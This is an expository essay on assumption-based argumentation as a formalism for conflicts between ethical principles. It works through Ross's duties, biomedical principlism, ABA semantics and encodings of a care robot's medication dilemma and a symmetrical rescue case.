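# Assumption-based argumentation and conflicts between ethical principles

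## How the framework represents principles and conflicts

Assumption-based argumentation, or ABA, is a logical framework for reasoning with statements that someone accepts only until there is an argument against them. Computer scientists developed it in the 1990s to model default reasoning, such as concluding that a bird flies and then withdrawing that conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin. Other researchers have since used ethical principles as the provisional statements. The framework then represents a moral conflict as attacks between principles, and a program can work out which principles are compatible.

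### Principles that collide

Most people hold several ethical principles, and eventually two of them require acts that nobody can perform together. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross built a theory around this fact in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He introduced the term *prima facie duty* for the claim that an act has on us because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. The act would be our duty outright if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation for wrongs done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but he did not think the list was complete.

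Ross thought the general principles were self-evident, much like the axioms of arithmetic, but that verdicts on particular acts were not. One component of an act's nature can make it a prima facie duty, but only its whole nature can make it our actual duty, and no principle derives the actual duty from the prima facie ones. He compared judging our actual duty to deciding whether a poem is beautiful on balance. He did think that not injuring people binds more strictly than helping them, and that promises, reparation and gratitude carry a good deal of weight. Beyond that, he wrote that for comparing the stringency of two duties, "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down".

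In medical ethics, Beauchamp and Childress (2026) defend four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, now in its ninth edition: respect for autonomy (people's own informed choices), nonmaleficence (not inflicting harm), beneficence (preventing harm and doing good) and justice (a fair distribution of benefits and burdens). The first edition dates from 1979, the same year as the Belmont Report on research ethics, which treated doing no harm as part of beneficence. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reports that Beauchamp and Childress separated the two for a reason close to Ross's, which is that people ordinarily talk about duties not to injure as distinct from duties to benefit, and as stricter.

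Beauchamp and Childress also regard their principles as prima facie. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) describes their two methods for handling conflicts. *Specification* narrows a principle to give definite guidance for a type of case. For instance, respecting the autonomy of patients who have become incompetent means following the directives they gave while competent. *Balancing* is reasoning about which norm should prevail when two conflict. Their example is a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether it could wait, and whether a colleague could take the case. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's life outweighs the promise to her son.

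Few people would dispute that answer, but critics object to how one reaches it. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, early critics whom Braus quotes, objected that no moral theory ties the four principles together, so they provide no unified guide to action. Braus adds that two principles may still contradict each other after both have been made specific. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that the problem is instead the lack of a theory of the good, which both specification and balancing need. Raanan Gillon, by contrast, considers the lack of a universal ranking a major advantage, since different cultures rank the principles differently. On either view, there is no procedure that will settle every conflict between principles, and Ross would not have expected one.

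ABA provides a notation for writing down principles, circumstances and how they affect each other, along with exact tests for which sets of principles are acceptable. It does not supply the missing procedure either.

### From default logic to attacks

The framework grew out of work on *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. An earlier system, David Poole's Theorist, let a reasoner add any assumptions to a theory so long as the result stayed consistent. In *An assumption-based framework for non-monotonic reasoning*, Bondarenko, Toni and Kowalski (1993) also required that an acceptable set of assumptions be able to counterattack every set that attacks it. They took the idea of attack and counterattack partly from Phan Minh Dung, citing a paper of his that was still in preparation. That paper came out in 1995 and founded what researchers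 now call *abstract argumentation*, which represents arguments as points in a diagram and attacks as arrows between them, ignoring the arguments' internal structure.

In the 1993 version, one set of assumptions attacked another by implying something logically inconsistent with one of its members. *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning* (Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues, 1997) dropped the requirement of inconsistency. It gave each assumption a *contrary*, a designated sentence that counts against the assumption if it can be derived. This change matters for ethics because two principles that conflict in a particular situation are seldom inconsistent as statements.

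The running example is the maxim that a person is innocent unless proved guilty. Written in classical logic as "if not guilty, then innocent", it wrongly requires the defence to prove that the accused is not guilty before we can conclude that the accused is innocent. The formula also allows the reverse inference from "not innocent" to "guilty". In the assumption-based version, "not guilty" is an assumption with "guilty" as its contrary, and a one-way rule leads from "not guilty" to "innocent". The accused is therefore innocent when the evidence proves nothing either way.

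### Language, rules, assumptions, contraries

An ABA framework has four components, which Čyras, Fan and colleagues, in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, define as follows.

- A *language*, which is simply the set of sentences in play.
- A set of *rules* of the form head ← body. Once someone has derived or assumed everything in the body, the head follows. A rule with an empty body is a *fact*: its head holds without any assumption.
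- A non-empty set of *assumptions*, drawn from the language.
- A mapping that gives every assumption exactly one *contrary*, which is also a sentence of the language.

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) represent general ethical principles as assumptions, the circumstances of a dilemma as facts, and the acts that the principles prescribe as conclusions. They present this as a natural way to write down Ross's prima facie duties.

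The physician's evening shows what this looks like. Take two assumptions, *keep_promises* and *care_for_patients*, and give them the contraries *promise_yields* and *care_yields*. One simple encoding needs six rules:

```
promised       ←
needs_care     ←
go             ← promised, keep_promises
stay           ← needs_care, care_for_patients
promise_yields ← stay, promised
care_yields    ← go, needs_care
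```

The top two lines are facts. The middle two derive an act from a principle and a circumstance. Under the last two, staying overrides the promise, and going overrides care of the patient.

An *argument* is a derivation of a sentence from a set of assumptions using the rules, where the set contains only assumptions that the derivation uses. It forms a tree with the conclusion at the root and only assumptions and facts at the leaves. For example, the rules derive *go* from the assumption *keep_promises* and the fact *promised*, then derive *care_yields* from *go* and the fact *needs_care*. Facts do not need to be assumed, so the argument depends only on *keep_promises* and is usually written {keep_promises} ⊢ care_yields. Every assumption also counts as an argument for itself.

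A set of assumptions *attacks* an assumption when that assumption's contrary can be derived from some part of the set. It attacks another set when it attacks at least one member of that set. So *keep_promises* attacks *care_for_patients* by the argument just given, and *care_for_patients* attacks *keep_promises* by a symmetrical argument.

Those two attacks follow from the rules and the contraries, so a reader who doubts an attack can trace it to a particular line. In abstract argumentation, attacks are part of the input, and the reader could only ask the person who specified them. The encoder still has to write the right rules, though. Without the last two, there would be no attacks, both principles would stand, and the framework would yield *go* and *stay* at once. The formalism doesn't include the fact that a physician can't be in two places at the same time. Even a conflict that everyone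 can see in the situation is missing from the computation until somebody states how one act bears on the other principle.

A contrary differs from a negation, though newcomers tend to confuse the two. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014) gives reasons for the distinction. The language may have no negation, and where it does, any sentence can have a negation but only assumptions have contraries. Two assumptions may share a contrary, and the relation need not be symmetric. For example, *promise_yields* is the contrary of *keep_promises*, but *promise_yields* is not an assumption and has no contrary of its own. Deriving *promise_yields* shows only that this promise gives way in this case, not that promises never bind. Ross describes a duty overridden by a weightier one in the same way.

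The rule for *go* depends on one feature of the situation, the promise, just as a prima facie duty in Ross's theory rests on one component of an act. Whether *keep_promises* survives depends on all the rules and facts in the framework together, as actual duty depends on the act's whole nature. But Ross's duties also differ in stringency, while attacks in plain ABA have no degrees of strength. Priorities between norms and numerical weights are additions to the basic framework.

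An argument can be attacked only through its assumptions, so rules cannot be attacked, and neither can an argument that rests on facts alone. For a rule to admit exceptions, its body must include an assumption. In the physician's case, the principles are those assumptions. The choice of assumptions therefore determines in advance what can be given up. The encoding above lets the physician set aside a principle, but not question whether the patient needs her.

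The *consequences* of a set of assumptions are all the sentences derivable from it or from part of it. Those of {care_for_patients} include both *stay* and *promise_yields*, so a position's consequences show which principles it overrides. A framework is *flat* when no assumption follows from other assumptions. Toni ensures this by requiring that no assumption be the head of a rule. Čyras and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, in which every set of assumptions already contains all the assumptions derivable from it. The two definitions differ only over rules whose bodies can never be derived. In moral terms, no principle in a flat framework generates another. If an encoder derived a duty of candour from respect for autonomy and treated both as assumptions, the framework would not be flat and would lose several of the guarantees that flat frameworks have.

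### Which sets of principles hold up

With the attacks in hand, the remaining task is to say which sets of assumptions are acceptable. There are several standard tests, which researchers call *semantics*, and a set that passes the chosen test is an *extension*, or a position. For flat frameworks they are these:

- A set is *conflict-free* if it does not attack itself.
- It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and attacks every set of assumptions that attacks it.
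- It is *complete* if it is admissible and contains every assumption that it defends. A set defends an assumption when it attacks every set that attacks that assumption.
- It is *preferred* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- It is *grounded* if it is the smallest complete set.
- It is *ideal* if it is the largest admissible set lying inside every preferred set.
- It is *stable* if it is conflict-free and attacks every assumption outside it.

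Conflict-freeness alone is too weak, as the presumption of innocence example shows. In the logic-programming version, "not innocent" is also an assumption, with "innocent" as its contrary. Bondarenko and colleagues point out in the 1997 paper that there are then two maximal conflict-free sets, {not guilty} and {not innocent}. No one should accept {not innocent}, because the assumption "not guilty" leads to "innocent" and so attacks it, and {not innocent} does not attack back. Admissibility rules it out for that reason, and {not guilty} is the only stable set.

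Stability is the most demanding test on the list. Every stable set is also admissible. If a set attacks a stable set S, it must contain at least one assumption from outside S, because S does not attack itself. S attacks every assumption outside it, so S attacks that set in return.

Not every preferred set is stable. A small framework from Toni's tutorial has three assumptions, *a*, *b* and *c*, in which *a* and *b* attack each other, *b* attacks *c*, and *c* attacks itself. The set {a} is admissible because it attacks *b* in return. It is also preferred, because adding *b* or *c* would create an internal conflict. However, it is not stable, because it does not attack *c*. The only stable set is {b}, which attacks both *a* and *c*.

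Whether that counts against {a} depends on what one wants from a moral position. A stable extension either accepts each principle in the framework or contains a reason against it. Bondarenko and colleagues called the stable semantics "unnecessarily opinionated" because it requires a verdict even on matters irrelevant to the question. Their complaint seems fair for a reasoner with thousands of unrelated beliefs. For a framework with two or four principles, all relevant to the case, a verdict on each is closer to what a person in a dilemma wants. However, some frameworks have no stable extension.

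The grounded extension is a cautious choice of assumptions. In a finite flat framework, one can build it by collecting the assumptions that nothing attacks, adding whatever those defend, and repeating until nothing new comes in. The result is unique and lies inside every preferred extension. It is the least *complete* set, as Bondarenko and colleagues correctly defined it in 1993. Baldi and colleagues call it the least *admissible* set. Read literally, that would make it empty in every flat framework, because the empty set has no members to attack and cannot attack itself, so it is always admissible. The least complete set can have members. In the innocence example, nothing attacks "not guilty", so every complete set contains it, and the grounded extension is {not guilty}. The error does not affect the 2025 paper's ethical results, which rest on stable extensions.

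When a framework has several extensions of the chosen kind, a statement holds *credulously* if it follows from at least one of them and *sceptically* if it follows from all of them. Credulous acceptance needs some care in ethics, because two acts may each be accepted credulously even though no single extension supports both.

### Two assumptions worked through

A small abstract example, which both Toni and Baldi and colleagues use, brings out most of these differences. There are two assumptions, *a* and *b*. The contrary of *a* is *ca* and the contrary of *b* is *cb*. There are three rules:

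```
ca ← a
ca ← b
cb ← a
```

So *a* attacks itself, *b* attacks *a*, and *a* attacks *b*. With two assumptions there are four sets to try.

| Set | Contraries it derives | Conflict-free | Admissible | Complete | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | none | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {a} | ca, cb | no | no | no | no |
| {b} | ca | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {a, b} | ca, cb | no | no | no | no |

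Any set containing *a* derives *ca* and so attacks itself, which means it is not admissible. That leaves the empty set and {b}. The assumption *a* attacks {b} by deriving *cb*, but {b} attacks *a* in return by deriving *ca*, so {b} is admissible. It is also stable because it attacks *a*, the only assumption outside it. {b} is the only preferred set and therefore the ideal one.

The empty set is always admissible. Both *a* and *b* are attacked, and the empty set attacks nothing in return, so it defends neither. It therefore already contains everything it defends, which makes it complete. Since no set is smaller, it is the grounded extension.

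The two answers differ in how much weight *a* gets. As a moral principle, *a* would be odd, since applying it gives a reason not to apply it. No defensible position includes *a*, and under the stable, preferred and ideal tests it is rejected and *b* is accepted. The grounded construction starts from assumptions that nothing attacks, so *b* does not qualify, because *a* attacks it even though *a* also defeats itself. Saying that "the framework accepts *b*" therefore assumes a choice of test.

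The same example can be worked through with arguments instead of assumptions. There are five arguments: {a} ⊢ a, {b} ⊢ b, {a} ⊢ ca, {b} ⊢ ca and {a} ⊢ cb. They produce eight attacks, where the assumptions produced three. The only stable set of arguments consists of {b} ⊢ b and {b} ⊢ ca, which are exactly the arguments that rest on *b*. This match is an instance of a general result that Čyras and colleagues state for flat frameworks. Collecting the arguments that an extension of assumptions supports gives an extension of arguments, and collecting the assumptions that an extension of arguments rests on gives an extension of assumptions. The correspondence is one to one for the complete, preferred, grounded, ideal and stable semantics. For admissible sets, several sets of arguments may correspond to one set of assumptions. Here {b} ⊢ ca is admissible both on its own and together with {b} ⊢ b,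 but both sets rest on {b}. Working with assumptions usually takes less work, and nothing is lost by it.

Toni shows that the ideal extension is not redundant by adding four assumptions to the example. Of these, *c* and *d* attack each other, both attack *e*, and *e* attacks *f*. There are now two preferred sets, {b, c, f} and {b, d, f}. Both contain *b* and *f*, but *f* has to be defended against *e*, which *c* does in one set and *d* does in the other. The set {b, f} therefore cannot defend itself, and the ideal extension is only {b}. The grounded extension is still empty. Similar cases arise in ethics when two parties reach the same conclusion for reasons that neither can accept from the other. Accepting whatever all the preferred sets share would keep such a conclusion, but the ideal extension excludes it.

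If we return to the example with two assumptions and delete the rule ca ← a, *a* no longer attacks itself, and the two assumptions simply attack each other. Both {a} and {b} are then stable, and the grounded and ideal extensions are empty. The physician's situation has the same structure. One stable position is {care_for_patients}, from which *stay* follows, and the other is {keep_promises}, from which *go* follows. Each act therefore holds credulously, but neither holds sceptically. Baldi and colleagues regard this sort of outcome as a virtue because they think the program should disentangle an ethical conflict and leave a person to resolve it.

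The answers to some of the questions that Beauchamp and Childress's physician asks herself could change this result without any further moral judgment. If a colleague can take the case, the encoder removes the fact *needs_care*, neither contrary can be derived, and the only stable extension contains both principles. The question of how much a life weighs against a library trip does require a further moral judgment, because no rule so far represents weight. An encoder could add the fact *life_at_stake* and a rule promise_yields ← life_at_stake. The empty set would then attack *keep_promises*, no set of assumptions could counter that attack, and {care_for_patients} would become the only stable extension and the grounded one as well. Every test on the list would then support her staying, because the encoder added that rule.

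## A patient who refuses medication

A care robot brings a patient her medicine, and she refuses it. The medicine would very probably help her, so beneficence favours giving it, while respect for autonomy favours accepting her refusal. Baldi and colleagues first work through this case in plain ABA, then give a second version that assigns numbers to the risk and the refusal.

The case in Baldi and colleagues comes from *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, by Dyoub and Lisi, who had adapted it from an earlier medical-ethics program. Dyoub and Lisi describe a competent adult with a chronic disease that a daily medicine keeps under control. Their robot must decide whether to try again to change her mind or to accept her decision as final. The patient in Baldi and colleagues is much worse off. She scores 9 out of 10 for the severity of her physical condition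 and 8 out of 10 for mental risk, and she could die without the medicine. The robot's choice is also starker, because the encoding only lets it give the medicine or not give it.

### Six rules, two positions

The assumptions are *respect_autonomy* and *act_beneficently*. Baldi and colleagues call their contraries *ca* and *cb*; the names *autonomy_yields* and *beneficence_yields* are easier to follow. With the acts shortened to *give* and *withhold*, the rules are:

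```
refuses            ←
high_risk          ←
give               ← high_risk, act_beneficently
withhold           ← refuses, respect_autonomy
autonomy_yields    ← give, refuses
beneficence_yields ← withhold, high_risk
```

Two action rules follow the two facts. Beneficence calls for giving the medicine when the risk is high, and autonomy calls for withholding it when the patient refuses. Under the last two rules, the contrary rules, giving medicine to someone who refuses it counts against respect for autonomy, and withholding it from someone at high risk counts against beneficence.

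The assumption *act_beneficently* and the fact *high_risk* yield *give*. From *give* and the fact *refuses*, the fifth rule yields *autonomy_yields*, which is the contrary of *respect_autonomy*. The resulting argument is {act_beneficently} ⊢ autonomy_yields, so *act_beneficently* attacks *respect_autonomy*. In the other direction, *respect_autonomy* and *refuses* yield *withhold*, and *withhold* and *high_risk* yield *beneficence_yields*, so *respect_autonomy* attacks *act_beneficently*.

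There are eight arguments. Two are the facts, which nothing can attack. Each principle supports three more: the principle itself, the act it calls for, and the contrary of the other principle. Each argument for a contrary attacks all three arguments that rest on the other principle, so there are six attacks between arguments but only two between assumptions.

Two assumptions allow four candidate sets:

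| Set | What follows, besides the facts | Conflict-free | Admissible | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | nothing | yes | yes | no |
| {act_beneficently} | give, autonomy_yields | yes | yes | yes |
| {respect_autonomy} | withhold, beneficence_yields | yes | yes | yes |
| both | give, withhold and both contraries | no | no | no |

Each principle on its own is a stable extension, and the two extensions support opposite acts. The grounded extension is empty, as it was in the example of the physician who had promised her son a trip to the library.

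The two cases differ in what happens if nobody chooses. The grounded extension is empty, so neither *give* nor *withhold* follows from it, and a robot programmed to act only on grounded conclusions would do nothing. For the patient, that is the same as withholding the medicine. The encoding requires an argument for *withhold*, even though withholding is what happens whenever the robot doesn't act. Caution in the formal sense therefore favours withholding in practice.

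### Changing the facts

If the patient does not refuse, the encoder deletes the fact *refuses*, and the rules for *withhold* and *autonomy_yields* can no longer fire. Without *withhold*, *beneficence_yields* cannot be derived either. No attacks remain, so the only stable extension contains both principles, and *give* follows from it. Baldi and colleagues report this result and say that giving the medicine then satisfies both principles.

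That is plausible for a patient who has agreed. However, the encoding has no sentence for agreement, only for refusal, so it treats a patient who is asleep, or whom nobody has asked, exactly like one who said yes. An encoder who thinks treatment requires actual consent could add a third assumption, *no_consent*, with the contrary *consents*, and replace the fourth and fifth rules:

```
withhold        ← no_consent, respect_autonomy
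autonomy_yields ← give, no_consent
```

Under this encoding, nothing attacks *no_consent* until someone records consent, so the conflict returns even for the sleeping patient, with stable extensions {act_beneficently, no_consent} and {respect_autonomy, no_consent}. Once *consents* is a fact, it defeats *no_consent*, both principles are accepted, and the patient gets her medicine. The two encodings give the same results when the patient says yes or no but different results when she says nothing, and ABA provides no basis for choosing between them.

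If we restore the refusal and delete *high_risk* instead, beneficence no longer requires the medicine. Neither contrary is derivable, so both principles stand again, and *withhold* follows. This result seems sensible, but it depends on the third rule, under which beneficence requires medicine only if the risk is high. Someone who thinks beneficence favours any treatment that would relieve the patient's pain would write a broader action rule. With a matching contrary rule, the conflict would return at low risk.

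The framework also matches facts to rules literally. Baldi and colleagues take the risk label from a fuzzy system, in which a value can belong to a category such as "high" to a degree. Its five labels range from very low to very high. When they introduce the system, they label a patient with 90% severity and 80% reduced mental capacity *very high*, but in the worked example a patient with the same scores is labelled *high*. If a program passed on *very high* unchanged, no rule would match it. Beneficence would not require any action, so the framework would accept both principles and withhold the medicine from the patient in the greatest danger. Someone who noticed the gap could fix it by adding a rule that derives *high_risk* from *very_high_risk*.

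The fuzzy system also contains a moral judgment that is easy to overlook. In Dyoub and Lisi's version, handwritten rules combine a doctor's severity score with the robot's estimate of the patient's mental condition, which is based on conversation, movement and facial expressions. When severity is high, the risk is medium if the patient's mental condition is good or very good, and high if it is bad. (An average condition gives a very high risk, worse than a bad one does, which looks like a mistake.) Under the six rules above, a lucid patient's refusal is therefore decisive, while a depressed patient's refusal creates a dilemma.

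Many people would accept that difference but would probably explain it differently. Depression can cast doubt on whether a refusal is the patient's considered choice, which is a question about autonomy. The encoding instead treats depression as a higher risk of harm, which comes under beneficence. An encoder could represent the doubt under autonomy by adding the condition *competent* to the bodies of the fourth and fifth rules. If *competent* is among the facts, the original dilemma returns. If it isn't, a refusal no longer supports withholding the medicine or counts against giving it, both principles stand, and the robot gives the medicine. Dyoub and Lisi stipulated that their patient was competent, whereas Baldi and colleagues describe theirs as having reduced mental capacity, so the two papers may be discussing different dilemmas.

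### Leaving out a contrary rule

In the variations so far, the encoder changed the facts about the patient or spelled out a condition on a principle. A more troubling change is to delete only the fifth rule, autonomy_yields ← give, refuses. Beneficence still calls for giving the medicine, and autonomy still calls for withholding it. But *autonomy_yields* can no longer be derived, so nothing attacks *respect_autonomy*, while *respect_autonomy* still attacks *act_beneficently*. The set {respect_autonomy} becomes the only stable extension and also the grounded extension. The medicine is therefore withheld under every test in the catalogue.

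The effect of all four combinations, with the same facts throughout, is as follows.

| Contrary rules present | Stable extensions | Grounded extension | Act supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | {act_beneficently} and {respect_autonomy} | { } | one in each stable extension |
| only beneficence_yields | {respect_autonomy} | {respect_autonomy} | withhold |
| only autonomy_yields | {act_beneficently} | {act_beneficently} | give |
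| neither | {act_beneficently, respect_autonomy} | the same | give and withhold together |

Deleting the fifth rule makes autonomy prevail. This is surprising because the rule sounds like a protection for the patient. In English, it states that giving medicine to someone who refuses it fails to respect her autonomy, so a modeller who cared about autonomy would be especially keen to include it. The rule works against autonomy because a contrary has two roles here. Baldi and colleagues want to reason about which principles an act satisfies and which it violates, and for that purpose *autonomy_yields* records a violation. In ABA, however, deriving a contrary is also an attack, so whatever violates a principle becomes a reason to give that principle up. Outside the formalism, violating a principle is not a reason to give it up; for example, someone breaking a promise is no argument against keeping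 promises.

The double role causes no problem when both contrary rules are present, because the attacks are then mutual and each position is listed with what must be given up to hold it. If the modeller leaves out one rule by mistake, the output is the same as if they had judged that autonomy always outweighs beneficence. A reader who sees only "withhold, under every semantics" would naturally take it for a strong result.

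A reader could find the gap by tracing each attack back to its rule, which takes a minute in a framework of six lines. An encoder could also prevent it by listing the pairs of incompatible acts and generating contrary rules in both directions for each pair. One-way attacks would then appear only where somebody had deliberately added or removed a rule. The number of rules grows quickly, though. Four principles that called for four mutually incompatible acts would need twelve contrary rules, and dropping any one of them would turn a mutual attack into a one-way attack.

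Even the conditions in a contrary rule can change which principles are accepted. Suppose the risk is not high and the encoder writes the sixth rule as beneficence_yields ← withhold, without mentioning risk. The robot still withholds the medicine, but the only stable extension is now {respect_autonomy}. Beneficence is rejected, whereas both principles were accepted in the original encoding. Unlike the original, this encoding implies that the patient lost something by being left alone.

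It is also sometimes right to have no contrary rules. Dyoub and Lisi asked whether the robot should try again to persuade the patient. If beneficence calls for *persuade* instead of *give*, and the person encoding the case thinks a second conversation does not infringe her autonomy, then neither act counts against the other principle. The robot can follow both principles by withholding the medicine for now and asking again later. Someone who regards repeated persuasion as pressure would add a contrary rule and get a conflict. Much of the original dilemma therefore comes from giving the robot only two options.

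### A third principle on one side

Baldi and colleagues mention that the medicine might have harmful side effects, which would bring in nonmaleficence, and that resources might be scarce, which would bring in justice. Their code comes with a fuller example that uses all four of Beauchamp and Childress's principles. Adding just one more principle shows something about how ABA treats numbers.

Let *avoid_harm* be a third assumption, with the contrary *harm_yields*. It takes one new fact and two new rules:

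```
severe_side_effects ←
withhold            ← severe_side_effects, avoid_harm
harm_yields         ← give, severe_side_effects
```

*Withhold* follows from *avoid_harm* and the new fact. The old sixth rule then derives *beneficence_yields*, so *avoid_harm* attacks *act_beneficently* without any further rule. *Act_beneficently* also attacks *avoid_harm*, because it leads to *give*, and *give* with the side effects leads to *harm_yields*. Beneficence is now in mutual conflict with both of the other principles, which do not conflict with each other.

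Of the eight possible sets, the three that combine *act_beneficently* with another principle attack themselves. The empty set is not stable because it attacks nothing. {respect_autonomy} and {avoid_harm} are each admissible, since each attacks beneficence in return, but neither is stable because neither attacks the other. That leaves two stable extensions, {act_beneficently} and {respect_autonomy, avoid_harm}. The grounded extension is still empty.

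Two principles now support withholding and one supports giving, but the outcome is the same standoff as before. Beneficence must counterattack each of its attackers, and a single derivation of *give* counterattacks both. A dozen more principles supporting withholding would not change this, provided *give* led to the contrary of each.

This may be a fault, since many people think that more reasons make a stronger case. Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* starts from that intuition, and *accrual* is the term for reasons combining their force. But counting principles would capture the intuition poorly, because verdicts about patients could then depend on whether an author separates nonmaleficence from beneficence, as Beauchamp and Childress do and the Belmont Report did not. The reasons may also overlap. If the patient is refusing the medicine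 because of its side effects, adding her refusal to the side effects would partly count the same consideration twice.

Not counting considerations therefore seems defensible, but plain ABA has no other way for two considerations to prevail jointly when neither would prevail alone. Prakken builds accrual into the logic as a form of inference and contrasts this with leaving it to whoever represents the knowledge. In the patient's case, leaving it to the encoder would mean writing a rule such as beneficence_yields ← refuses, severe_side_effects, so the encoder would again have done the weighing. The two facts together would then defeat beneficence, much as *life_at_stake* defeated the physician's promise, and {respect_autonomy, avoid_harm} would be the only stable extension. More recently, in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues have formalised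 an ethical theory in which reasons carry weights and used those weights to measure the strength of arguments, which requires more than rules, assumptions and contraries.

The encoder must also choose which action each principle supports. Avoiding harm favours withholding the medicine if the harm is its side effects. But the risk that Dyoub and Lisi calculate is also a risk of physical harm, the kind a sick patient may suffer without her medicine. An encoder with that harm in mind would have *avoid_harm* support *give* when the risk is high, and would have withholding at high risk count against *avoid_harm*. The stable extensions would then be {act_beneficently, avoid_harm} and {respect_autonomy}.

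With both sets of rules in place, *avoid_harm* implies both acts at once. It also implies its own contrary, so it attacks itself and drops out of every position, and the original two stable extensions return. This result is partly right, since every available act does harm of some kind. But the size of the two harms ought to matter, and the principle needed to compare them has been excluded.

### Restating the dilemma

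A sceptic could object that none of this helps anybody decide. The original example started with two principles and two acts, and the framework only sorted them into pairs. Whoever wrote the six rules already knew that beneficence favoured the medicine and that autonomy opposed it. The framework produced a single answer about a patient who refuses a medicine she badly needs only when someone had added, removed or restricted a rule to get that answer.

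Dyoub and Lisi report a related complaint from the logician Marek Sergot about a different argumentation system, which others had applied to a dilemma involving a group of diabetic people. Sergot said that representing the case as argumentation did not work well and did not scale. That system was based on values, so his criticism does not apply directly to ABA, but the growth in contrary rules suggests that ABA also has a scaling problem.

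Baldi and colleagues would accept much of the description but deny that it is a criticism, since they want a machine that "disentangles, rather than solve[s]" the conflict and leaves the choice to a person. Disentangling is useful even in this small case. It shows what each position gives up, and the variations identify the questions that determine the answer: whether the patient is competent, how great the risk is, and whether somebody could talk to her again. A nurse who learned that the patient had misunderstood what the medicine was for might find no conflict left to resolve. With more principles and facts, the compatible sets would also be harder to find by inspection, and a person working without the program could easily get them wrong.

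Later work by two of the same researchers gives a further reason for not forcing one answer. In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) argue that people legitimately differ over how to rank autonomy and beneficence, and that testing a system against a single gold standard hides this. Their newer system uses fuzzy rules, still written by human experts, instead of ABA. It recommends an act, reports how much each principle contributed, and compares the result with the expectations of several stakeholders. The system passes if, in every case, at least one stakeholder's view agrees with it closely enough. This standard is lenient, much like credulous acceptance, and both giving and withholding the medication could meet it for this patient.

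Baldi and colleagues appeal to an ideal of partnership that is less clear about who decides than their reply suggests. For the idea of *symbiotic* AI, in which people and machines work as a team, they cite *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI* (Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi, 2024). But Carnevale and colleagues describe a genuine symbiosis as one where the two parties may be equals in decision-making and the machine may amend a decision or step in directly. Baldi and colleagues therefore need a separate argument for leaving the choice to a person.

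Handing the decision to a person also requires that someone be available. The robot in the example is alone with the patient, and she goes without her medicine while it waits for an answer. Dyoub and Lisi include consulting the doctor among the robot's possible responses, which would be the natural way to hand the decision over, but the ABA encoding contains no such act. The patient has also already made a choice. If the robot passes the question to a doctor or a nurse, it treats her refusal as one consideration for somebody else to weigh, and a defender of her autonomy would object to that.

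## Two people in danger and one rescuer

Ann and Ben are both drowning, and a rescuer with a small boat has time to reach only one of them. The principle that one should save a life in danger requires the rescuer to save each of them, so the conflict arises from a single principle, not from two as it did when the patient refused her medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes such conflicts as *symmetrical*. Its main example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and adds that both will die if she refuses. Ranking principles doesn't help in such a case, because the same principle supports both options.

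The symmetry also affects the encoding. If an encoder enters the principle as one assumption, that assumption yields both rescues. Each rescue counts against the duty to the other person, so the assumption attacks itself and the framework has no stable extension. The encoder therefore needs a separate assumption for each person: *duty_to_ann*, with the contrary *ann_yields*, and *duty_to_ben*, with the contrary *ben_yields*. There are eight rules:

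```
ann_in_danger   ←
ben_in_danger   ←
save_ann        ← ann_in_danger, duty_to_ann
save_ben        ← ben_in_danger, duty_to_ben
ann_yields      ← save_ben, ann_in_danger
ben_yields      ← save_ann, ben_in_danger
someone_rescued ← save_ann
someone_rescued ← save_ben
```

As in the patient's case, the two assumptions attack each other, each alone is a stable extension, and the grounded extension is empty. This example adds *someone_rescued*, which follows from both stable extensions.

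### A conclusion with two rival arguments

These rules produce ten arguments. Two are the facts, and each duty supports four more: for the duty itself, for the rescue, for the contrary of the other duty, and for *someone_rescued*. There are two stable sets of arguments, each containing the facts and the four arguments that rest on one of the duties, *duty_to_ann* or *duty_to_ben*. Each set contains a different argument for *someone_rescued*, and the sets share only the facts.

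Logicians call a statement like this a *floating conclusion*. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, credits the phrase to David Makinson and Karl Schlechta (1991) and likes the image of a conclusion floating above the conflicting arguments for it. He also distinguishes variants of credulous and sceptical acceptance. A credulous reasoner may accept whatever any extension supports, or may pick one extension and keep to it. A sceptical reasoner may look for conclusions that the extensions share or for arguments that they share.

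In ABA, comparing conclusions differs from comparing arguments in the order of two operations, taking consequences and intersecting. Let E₁ and E₂ be the extensions {duty_to_ann} and {duty_to_ben}, and let Cn(E) be the consequences of a set E. Someone who compares conclusions computes Cn(E₁) ∩ Cn(E₂), which contains the two facts and *someone_rescued*. Someone who compares arguments computes Cn(E₁ ∩ E₂). The extensions share no assumptions, so this is Cn(∅), which contains only the two facts.

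| A statement is accepted if it follows from | save_ann | save_ben | someone_rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one stable extension | yes | yes | yes |
| every stable extension | no | no | yes |
| the assumptions that all stable extensions share | no | no | no |
| the grounded extension | no | no | no |

### The yacht and the lifeboat

Makinson and Schlechta held that a statement is acceptable when every extension supports it, even if the supporting arguments differ. Matthew Ginsberg had made the same point with the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks hold extreme political views on the use of force, so Ginsberg concluded that Nixon must too. Horty replies that a Quaker Republican might instead be moderate.

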